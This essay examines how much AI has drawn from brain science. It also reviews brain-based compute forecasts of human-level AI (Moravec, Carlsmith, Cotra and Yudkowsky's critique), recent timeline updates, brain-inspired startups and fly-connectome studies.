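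| None | Backpropagation (1986); LSTMs, recurrent networks with longer memories (1997); dropout (2012); word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers (2013); generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another (2014); the Adam training method (2014); batch normalisation, which steadies training (2015); residual connections, which let signals skip layers (2015); transformers (2017); mixtures of experts, which use only part of a network at a time (2017); scaling laws (2020); diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise (2020); reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) |

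Thirteen of the twenty took nothing from the brain, and both strong cases date from before 1990. But some placings are open to dispute, including that of dropout. In this technique, the training program switches off randomly chosen artificial neurons at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Zador says it draws on randomness in the brain, and The Transmitter's other essay likens it to synapses that fail to transmit. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the work, has given other accounts of its origin. In one, he noticed that his bank kept moving its tellers around and guessed that this made it harder for them to conspire. The 2014 paper on dropout compares it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together.

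Counting advances is also a crude way to measure how much AI has taken from brain science, because it gives each advance the same weight. Batch normalisation speeds up the training of some networks, but most of the other advances in the table would make no sense without artificial neurons. Any calculation of how much brain research speeds up AI that relies on such a count depends heavily on how the advances are weighted.

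Hassabis and Gershman could agree on nearly every date in this history and still disagree about how much AI has taken from brain science. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as well as the study of neurons, and they count findings that supported existing algorithms as well as those that inspired new ones, so they include both dopamine and replay. Gershman is stricter and counts a finding only if engineers learned something new from it. His standard is the right one for testing whether machines must wait for brain science, because engineers who had already written an algorithm did not need neuroscientists to find it in a monkey first.

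Even the generous reading only partly supports Hawkins. AI's biggest borrowing from brain science was a rough idea of what neurons do. Rosenblatt used it without the understanding that Hawkins says must come first, years before anyone could explain how neurons produce intelligence, and nobody can explain it fully today.

### The NeuroAI agenda

Hawkins was one of 27 researchers, led by Zador, who in 2023 called for more investment in NeuroAI, research that uses brain science to improve AI and uses AI to model the brain. They said neuroscience has long driven progress in AI, and cited convolutional networks and reinforcement learning as examples. They also admitted that much current work in machine learning proceeds independently of neuroscience and builds on methods that the brain inspired long ago.

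They argued for going back to the brain because of what AI still did badly. No AI system, they wrote, could match the physical skills of a four-year-old child, or even of simple animals. They proposed an "embodied Turing test" in which artificial animals would have to behave as capably as real ones. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. This identifies a gap in AI, but it doesn't follow that neuroscience is the best way to fill it.

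Commenters on *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*, an online post about the proposal, disagreed about how much the signatures mattered. One thought they were important because the 27 signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and others with influence over what large laboratories work on. Another said that a view can have 27 supporters and still be losing popularity. Many of the signatories were also neuroscientists asking for investment in their own field. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence that depends less on people's accounts of their own influences.

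### Citations and careers

The neuroscientist Renato Duarte looked for such evidence in researchers' citations of earlier work. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he reports that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

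AI tools for brain research are easy to find. DeepLabCut, for example, tracks animals' movements in videos, so researchers don't have to mark the position of every paw by hand. Speakers at a National Academies workshop said that AI is becoming essential for processing brain data (*Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, 2024). A paper that uses such a tool adds to the links between the fields, but it is no more about how brains think than a paper that uses a better microscope.

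Citations can show which papers researchers read, or at least wanted to mention, but they are worse at showing where ideas came from. An engineer who uses a convolutional network today will probably cite a recent version of it, or the software, and not Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cat vision, so citations understate the influence of brain science. They can also overstate it when engineers cite research on the hippocampus to support a method they would have used anyway.

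Duarte's analysis drew two replies, both on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* topic page. One argues that neuroscience has had a substantial influence on AI, because a rising number of AI papers use ideas from it and many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. But the number of papers can rise while their share falls. In an invented example, if 100 out of 1,000 AI papers once drew on neuroscience and 300 out of 30,000 do now, the number has tripled and the share has dropped from 10% to 1%. The parallels, like the one between bats and sonar, don't show that one was copied from the other.

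The other reply suggests tracing influence through the people who carried ideas between the fields, which does reveal influence that citations miss. Hinton kept working on neural networks through decades when most AI researchers thought them a dead end, largely because he was convinced that the brain must learn by changing the strengths of its connections. Deep learning might have arrived much later without that conviction, which wouldn't appear in any list of borrowed mechanisms. DeepMind also employs researchers who work in both fields, such as Kim Stachenfeld, whom Brain Inspired's *BI 193 Kim Stachenfeld* introduces as someone who "walks both lines".

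But people can change fields without bringing many ideas along. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* describes a researcher named Battista, who studied how the brain makes subjective choices, such as what to have for dinner, and then joined Meta to work on the networks that recommend posts. He says the work is much like academic research, except that he can see at once whether a small change made people like the recommendations more. He describes taking with him a way of working that he might have learned in many other sciences.

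David Sussillo, who signed the 2023 agenda, has worked in both AI and neuroscience, spending almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him in The Transmitter, nevertheless presents the two fields as having diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while discoveries in neuroscience may still help AI in the long term.

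### What there was to borrow

If AI has taken little from brain science, the reason could be that engineers have little to learn from brains, or that neuroscientists have had little to teach them so far. Rosenblatt could not have copied the wiring of a fly's brain in 1958, because nobody finished mapping one until 2024. Hubel and Wiesel's discovery was useful because it was exact enough for Fukushima to build a model from it. Most findings about the brain are not that exact. For example, a scan may show that some region becomes active when people plan a journey, but an engineer can't write a program from that.

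If this defence were right and engineers had only been waiting for more facts about the brain, they would have borrowed more between 1990 and 2020, when neuroscience grew enormously. Instead, the strong cases of borrowing stopped. Some engineers did try. In 2017, DeepMind researchers took an idea from studies of how synapses in mice become stable after learning. When their network moved on to a new task, they kept the weights that mattered most for old tasks nearly fixed. The network learned several Atari games in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. But people who train language models more often prevent forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data.

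Engineers may also have less use for new discoveries about the brain than they once did, because their machines now work so differently from it. Digital computers easily perform operations that would be difficult for neurons, so a mechanism that evolved to get around the limits of living cells may solve a problem that engineers don't have.

These are good reasons to expect modest help from more findings of the kind neuroscientists already have. They are weaker evidence about the brain's rules of plasticity. Nobody has worked out most of those rules, so engineers haven't been able to try them, and the history of borrowing can't show whether they would be useful.

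## Can the brain be used to predict when AI will match people?

Engineers have made little use of recent discoveries about the brain, but several forecasters have used rough figures for how many neurons and synapses it has, and how often the neurons fire, to estimate how much computation a machine would need to match a person. They then predicted when such a machine would arrive.

In his review of Bostrom's book, Koch said that any date for general AI is "fraught with uncertainty" while people don't understand what they mean by intelligence. Predictions based on the brain were meant to get round this difficulty. Koch nevertheless noted in Scientific American that most experts expected such AI before 2100 if trends continued.

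Forecasters can avoid part of the difficulty by specifying what the machine has to do. They don't need a theory of intelligence to check whether an AI can do an accountant's job, for example. But they still need a way to estimate how much work remains, which a theory of intelligence might have provided.

Biological anchors are estimates of the computation AI will need, based on the brain, a human lifetime, the genome or evolution. The brain uses a limited amount of computation to do everything a person can do, so that amount must be enough for a machine with the right software. A forecaster can try to measure the amount without knowing how the software works, then estimate when computers will be able to supply it.

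### How fast is a brain?

The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that processes images before sending them to the rest of the brain. He assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, and estimated that a computer could do the same with a billion calculations per second. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him about 10^13 calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, around 2010, as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but AI had not matched people by then.

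The method appealed to forecasters partly because large errors in estimating the brain's speed seemed to matter little. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become ten times faster in five years, so a tenfold underestimate would make the forecast only five years too early.

The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain came from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) describes consulting more than 30 experts and trying four methods.

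The method Carlsmith trusted most was to count the brain's signals. He thought the brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and that the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That means 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to calculate a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complex. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Calculating when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, at 100 to a million FLOP per second for each of the 10^11 neurons.

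Carlsmith thought learning would probably fit within the same range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow, but he was less sure of this. He also thought the brain's other chemical and electrical signals would add little. Some evidence points to higher numbers. One group trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and a whole brain of such networks might need about 10^21 FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling every one may be wasteful.

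His second method was Moravec's, which starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can do. Recent networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. One reason is that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where moving things will go and adapting to different levels of light. But the networks may also be doing far more arithmetic than the job requires. If they aren't, the whole brain might need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second.

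The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP's worth of computation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than that many FLOP per second. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses how fast the brain moves information as evidence of how much it can compute.

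Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to do whatever a brain can do, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. A $10,000 graphics chip of the time could do up to 10^14.

Carlsmith compared his task to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Someone who counts its 100,000 bricks learns that 100,000 are enough, but not how to build a bridge or whether a better builder could manage with 20,000. He stressed that the right software might be very hard to create.

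### From running a mind to training one

Moravec estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and his critics could reply that nobody knew what software to run. Deep learning let forecasters estimate the difficulty of creating that software too, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody could have written directly.

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, made such a forecast in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much companies would spend on it. Her anchors were of four kinds:

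- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain does while a person grows up.
- The neural network anchors assume a network that runs about as fast as a brain, and use the record of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, which has to act for years before it finds out how well it did.
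- The evolution anchor is the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived. It comes to more than 10^40 FLOP, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for that long does 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. With Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, the lifetime total is between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

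The neural network anchors depend heavily on how long a trial lasts. A model that predicts the next word can be scored at once, but scoring one that runs a business might take months. Suppose a network runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and needs 10^14 trials, a number invented for the example. Training takes 10^29 FLOP if each trial lasts one second, and about 10^34 FLOP if each lasts a day (about 10^5 seconds). Cotra therefore made separate estimates for trials of different lengths.

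She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined the results. The median date for transformative AI was 2052, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and nearly an 80% chance by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

### A lifetime beside a training run

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that can be compared with the lifetime anchor. They appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his response to a proposal for limiting how fast AI advances. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his disclosure that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that this figure includes the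 later stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more.

| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | About 10^23 |
| A brain over 30 years, at 10^15 FLOP per second | About 10^24 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Training most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10^26 |
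| All nervous systems in the history of evolution | More than 10^40 |

If Carlsmith's central guess is right, most of these Claude models took less than a hundred human lifetimes of computation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about twenty. GPT-4 did not match people across nearly all mental tasks, so the lifetime anchor, taken literally, was too low for the methods of 2023. This is to be expected, because evolution gives a baby's brain a head start that a language model lacks.

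The evolution anchor looks much too high, at least for skilled work such as programming. Claude models already do a lot of that work, and training most of them took less than a hundred-trillionth of the computation the anchor estimates. The comparison doesn't show where between those two amounts the requirement for AGI lies. It also covers only computation, so the ratio would be the same if the models had learned nothing useful.

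### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, rejected the whole idea of using the brain's computation to predict when AI will match people. He argued that how much computation a task needs depends on how much the builder knows, so the brain's total is only the amount that one peculiar method uses.

For example, a clerk who alphabetizes a million names by comparing every name with every other makes about 500 billion comparisons. A standard method that sorts small groups and merges them needs about 20 million. Measuring the clerk's work would not show how fast a computer has to be to sort the names.

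Yudkowsky thinks a forecaster needs to know the trend in computing power, the trend in knowledge of how to build minds, and how much computation is needed at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of computing power but nothing for the other two. Yudkowsky compares him to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Yudkowsky also offers a parody in which AGI might arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because the brain uses about 20 watts. This is obviously silly, because brains and chips use energy in such different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only sounds more sensible because people know less about it.

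The parody is a little unfair, because brains and machines do some of the same jobs, and these give some evidence of how their computation compares. Carlsmith mentions a network that needs a billion FLOP to sort a picture into one of a thousand categories with roughly human accuracy. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP per second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so its share of the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second would be 10^13 to 10^14. The network uses a thousandth of that or less, but its job is easier, since the visual cortex also helps to guide movement, make predictions and learn. There is no comparable evidence about watts, but even this evidence leaves a lot of room for error.

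Defenders of Cotra's report also replied that it set a rough limit on how long AI would take, more than it predicted how AI would arrive. They argued that if engineers could train a network with as much computation as evolution used, they would probably succeed even without clever ideas, and better ideas would only bring the date forward. That is a sensible use of a biological anchor, but it assumes that engineers will know how to use so much computation. Moravec's forecast failed because engineers had the computation but didn't know how to use it.

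Yudkowsky did not think that ignorance made AGI remote. He was confident a good enough designer could build a mind that used less computation than a brain. Few neurons can fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain must do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps one after another. A fast chip can do the work of many slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse is not always possible because some steps need the results of earlier ones. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

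### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that most of the premises of Cotra's forecast had held up. AI improved mainly through more computation, and spending grew about as fast as Cotra had predicted. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Yet Alexander no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible.

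He traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI estimated the real figure at about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of programs that label photographs. The best program of 2019 could match the accuracy of a 2012 program with a forty-fourth of the computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, since researchers couldn't test their ideas on it directly. Later research showed that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and labelling photographs had become easy. She had acknowledged that she had studied this part of the model least.

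Forecasters combine computation and algorithms in a measure called effective compute. If a company has twice as much computation as before, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's data implied 10.7 times. To grow by a factor of 10^12, which is roughly the distance Alexander has in mind, would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Starting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own median was later because she expected spending to grow more slowly after a while.)

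Tom Davidson updated the model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

None of these corrections came from neuroscience. Alexander adds that the strangest anchors hardly affected the result, because the very high and very low ones cancelled each other out. If Cotra had used only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from trials lasting hours to days, her dates would have been almost the same.

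*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* finds that defence alarming. It imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, but whose range runs from the return of Christ to the arrival of generous aliens. A prime minister who was told that these extremes cancel out would wonder about the rest of the forecast. Averaging estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, such as people's guesses at the weight of a cow, but it helps much less when nobody has a reason to think any of the estimates is connected to the answer.

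This criticism of the method is sound, and it is hard to see why the number of prehistoric nematodes should affect forecasts of when AI will arrive. But *Contra* goes too far when it treats the question of whose forecast was closest as settled, because AGI had not arrived by December 2026. Cotra also deserves credit for stating her assumptions precisely enough that others could find the faulty one and replace it.

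### Forecasts that leave the brain out

Many forecasters still use Cotra's framework, but without its comparisons to biology. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs and when a company will have it. It bases the compute requirement on what AI can already do rather than on the brain.

The forecast first relied on time horizons. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long people take to do various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The longer the tasks a model can handle, the closer it presumably is to replacing a programmer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) now estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated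 coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

Part of that change was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had previously thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year after a new model impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Biological anchors had much the same problem, because forecasters could draw the trend but did not know where on it to put AGI.

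The forecasters therefore began to look at how much faster AI makes programmers work. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, and the gain of 0.5 doubles every six months. After 18 months the gain is 4, so they work five times as fast. This speedup is closer to what the forecasters care about than a brain's FLOP per second, though measuring it depends partly on people's reports of their own productivity.

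In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that happening by November at under 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

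All of them now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Most of their simple methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several extrapolate the same recent acceleration, some of it at a single company, so the methods are not independent. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

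Other forecasters give later dates. When Alexander wrote his retrospective in early 2026, the dates under discussion for AGI ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Dates beyond that came mostly from people who expected the current approach to AI to fail.

Timing may explain a little of the gap. Those dates came before METR's estimate and before the mathematical results of the autumn.

The main disagreement is probably about where today's trends will lead. If AI speeds up AI research, each advance brings the next one sooner, and progress in programming could soon spread to everything else. If the speed-up stalls, or if law and teaching depend on skills that are hard to score, AI could automate programming in 2028 and still take decades to master every office job. Google said that its AI was not building itself yet, as Decrypt reported in October, but evidence from one company cannot settle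 the disagreement.

Better measurements of AI do not remove the difficulty. In November OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models predicted text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error on the company's test fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then began falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, improvement in the models' measured abilities did not speed up by a similar amount.

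The two measures had also diverged before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. Forecasters can easily measure these errors exactly, unlike the brain's speed, but they still have to guess which abilities a given level of error implies.

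### How much should ignorance of the brain widen a forecast?

A forecaster who does use the brain can easily work out how much uncertainty about its speed adds to the forecast. Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it grows by that factor in about four years. At Cotra's rate of 3.6 times a year, it takes about seven. So even a perfect measurement of the brain's speed would narrow the forecast by only a few years, as long as growth stays fast.

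If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, perhaps because companies ran out of money or electricity, the same total increase would take about 23 years, so not knowing the brain's speed would matter much more.

The amount of computation needed to train a mind is more uncertain, because estimates based on a human lifetime and on all of evolution differ by a factor of more than 10^16. Better brain scans might reduce this uncertainty slightly if they showed how much of a person's ability comes from genes and how much from experience. But most of the uncertainty is about how well engineers' methods learn, and the best evidence on that comes from training and testing models.

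Cotra's mistake shows the danger of being too certain about such a quantity. Marius Hobbhahn, an early commentator on her report, pointed out that she had treated algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a range. Partly for that reason, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now consider typical.

Forecasts therefore deserve wide ranges, as the sceptic says, but this uncertainty is not a reason to expect a late date. A machine might need much less computing speed than the brain has, since evolution had to build with slow, noisy cells, or it might need more, since engineers may never find methods as good as the brain's. Allen and Greaves were confident that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, which required as much knowledge of the remaining work as being confident that it would. Alexander criticises people who notice that a forecast could be wrong and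 then carry on as though nothing will happen, since the forecast could also be too late.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, measured in years, is larger on the late side. In December 2026, a forecast of 2028 can be too late by only about two years, because AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it can be too early by decades. Some necessary ability may depend on a mechanism that nobody has yet found in the brain or anywhere else. A reasonable forecaster should leave some probability for that, which extends the late end of the range. But it does not justify moving the whole range later and ruling out the next few years, because that would mean claiming to know that such a mechanism is needed.

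## Would progress in brain science speed AI up?

If AI lacks some mechanism that brains have, neuroscientists may find it first, and engineers could then use it to reach AGI sooner. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose chief technology officer helped invent the transformer, pointed out in September that biological intelligence learns continuously and needs far less data than AI to generalise well. Brains also use very little power. Sakana doesn't expect anyone will have to copy a real brain, but it suspects these gaps reveal something important about intelligence.

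### Data, memory and power

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. A child hears perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard.

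*Better Wings*, a post by Alphabet's venture capital firm GV, claims more broadly that companies train models on more data than a person perceives in a lifetime. This is true of words but doubtful if the data includes everything that reaches the eyes. The two optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so her eyes have sent her brain some 115 trillion bytes, while Llama 3's training text takes up about 60 trillion. Still, what she sees can't fully explain why she needs so few words to learn language, because blind children learn to talk too.

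The gap in words has not closed since 2024. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. But models learn much more from their training text than a child learns from listening, including chemistry, case law and dozens of languages. They can also learn quickly once they are trained. If someone makes up a word and uses it twice in a question, the model can usually use it correctly in the answer.

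Such learning doesn't last, and brains are also better at continual learning. A language model's weights normally stay the same after training, so it can use what someone tells it only while the text fits in its context window, the amount it can take in at once. In 2024 Google offered a window of 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 150 words a minute, a person would take 167 hours to hear that much, or about ten days of waking life.

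Developers have AI agents write notes to files and read them again later, much as an employee who could remember only the past ten days would need to do. By late 2026 this worked well enough for long programming tasks. It works less well for skills that are hard to write down. For example, an agent can read in its notes that a customer is touchy without knowing how to handle him.

The best-known gap is in power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while one Nvidia H100, a chip many companies use for AI, draws up to 700, or 35 times as much. But the chip may finish a job much faster, so comparing power alone can mislead. In 2025 Google put the energy for a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 watt-hours. Suppose a one-page letter takes ten times that, or 2.4 watt-hours. A person who spends an hour writing the letter uses 20 watt-hours in her brain alone. Her letter may be better,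 and harder tasks can take a model far more energy, but AI already uses less energy than the brain for some work.

The brain's advantage is clearest in training. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 31 million hours of H100 GPU time, or nearly 22 million kilowatt-hours at full power, which is about 4,000 times as much. But Meta had to train the model only once and anyone can copy it, whereas every child has to learn to read.

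### Two expensive bets

In June 2026, WIRED reported that investors had put $500 million into Flourish, a company looking for what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm" (summarised in Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). The deal valued Flourish at $2.5 billion, and about a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Bloomberg had described the fundraising talks in April (*Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation*, 2026). One of Flourish's founders, Thomas Reardon, is a neuroscientist who earlier helped create the web browser Internet Explorer.

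Flourish is building a neuroscience laboratory and plans to equip it with electron microscopes. It will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many neuroscientists think play a key part in how the cortex processes information. Hawkins recommends a similar approach, finding out what procedure the brain uses and then building it without the rest of the biology. The company expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to offer a model that learns continually and runs on consumer devices.

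According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), Flourish wants its system to run on 20 to 50 watts, between 1/35 and 1/14 of what an H100 graphics chip draws. The company has not shown a working system that comes close to its goals, and engineers have worked on brain-inspired chips for years without displacing graphics chips. No one knows whether the brain has a single core algorithm, either.

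Another company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $1 billion in October, twice as much, though it has no product on sale, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. It wants to train AI with less data and computation. One of its investors, Sequoia Capital, makes this sound like brain research. Its *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* describes the aim as building models inspired by "the data efficiency of biology".

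The company seems to take little more than that aim from biology. Its founders told Bloomberg they were writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, which doesn't require knowing anything about neurons. One of them, Aidan Smith, came from the brain-implant company Neuralink, but he treats the brain mainly as proof that better learning algorithms are possible, and engineers can take encouragement from that without reading any neuroscience. If Flapping Airplanes succeeds, it will have eliminated one of the brain's advantages over AI with hardly any help from brain science, much as the inventors of the transformer managed without it.

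### What is a fly's wiring worth?

Flourish's plan depends on brain tissue containing something that engineers can use. Joshua Vogelstein, whom the investor Catalio Capital lists as a co-founder of Flourish, helped to run an early test of this idea with the fruit fly. In *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used the connectome of a fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as the fixed middle of an artificial network, and trained only the connections into and out of it.

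The network correctly classified 58% of a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 52% for a simpler network with random fixed connections in the middle. After training on 10,000 chess games, a version of the network solved about 60% of a set of chess puzzles, nearly ten times the score the researchers give for transformers with so little training.

The fly's wiring may have contributed little to the chess result, even though the result looks like the sample efficiency that AI lacks. Before a position reached the fly's wiring, another network processed it as a diagram that linked squares by the possible moves between them and marked captures and defences. The transformers had to learn these relationships. Training on a hundred times as many games raised the score only from 59% to 63%, which suggests that the diagram supplied much of the skill from the start.

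Yu and colleagues also didn't compare the fly's wiring with a scrambled version of itself, and such comparisons can change the result. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, to tell which way an edge was moving. The model and a randomly wired network both started from weights already tuned to the fly's wiring. After five training steps, the model's error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network. But its advantage in accuracy disappeared when both networks started from the same random weights.

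The fly's wiring also seemed to work with less activity, which would save energy in a real brain. But it showed no such advantage when Dhiman compared it with a scrambled version in which every neuron kept its original number of inputs and outputs. The tests ran for at most ten training steps, and this scrambling moved at most a third of the connections, so the wiring may have benefits that the tests didn't detect.

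Other results are mixed. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad, 2026) describes tests of the circuit a fly uses to track which way it is facing. A model with the real wiring held a direction to within about 1.7 degrees. It did better than 24 of 30 scrambled versions that kept each neuron's number of connections, but it had a 23% chance of ranking that high by luck. All 30 scrambled versions did better than the real wiring at tracking turns.

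*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) is more favourable to the fly's wiring. Its model, based on an adult fly's whole brain, learned to recognise colours and shapes and to distinguish different numbers of objects. It outperformed randomised networks that used as little wiring. That efficiency would matter a great deal to a fly, which has to grow and carry every connection, but it matters less to an engineer, because a computer can simulate a long connection as easily as a short one.

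Engineers may still find a brain map useful, but so far it isn't clear that a fly's wiring works better than a good imitation of it. All these studies test only the fly's wiring, not the rules by which its connections change.

### The danger of half a brain

Some people who fear superintelligence think brain research could be dangerous well before it is complete. They worry about partial brain emulation, which means a program that reproduces some of the brain's useful mechanisms but not a whole mind, or the knowledge needed to write such a program. The program needn't resemble a brain; a model of one neuron would count if it stayed accurate for weeks.

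Bostrom gave an earlier form of this warning in *Superintelligence*. He thought that a push for whole brain emulation might first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying a person. A faithful copy of a kind woman would presumably still be kind, but a machine that used only her brain's learning rules might want anything. The fuller argument, as its supporters put it in 2026, goes roughly like this:

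1. To emulate a mind, researchers need many separate things, including wiring maps, accurate models of neurons and the rules of plasticity.
2. Some of these are much harder to get than others, so researchers will have several of them long before they have them all.
3. Some of the early ones will contain part of what makes brains intelligent.
4. AI developers will find out about them and put them to use.
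5. So research aimed at whole brain emulation will speed AI up before it produces a copy of anyone.

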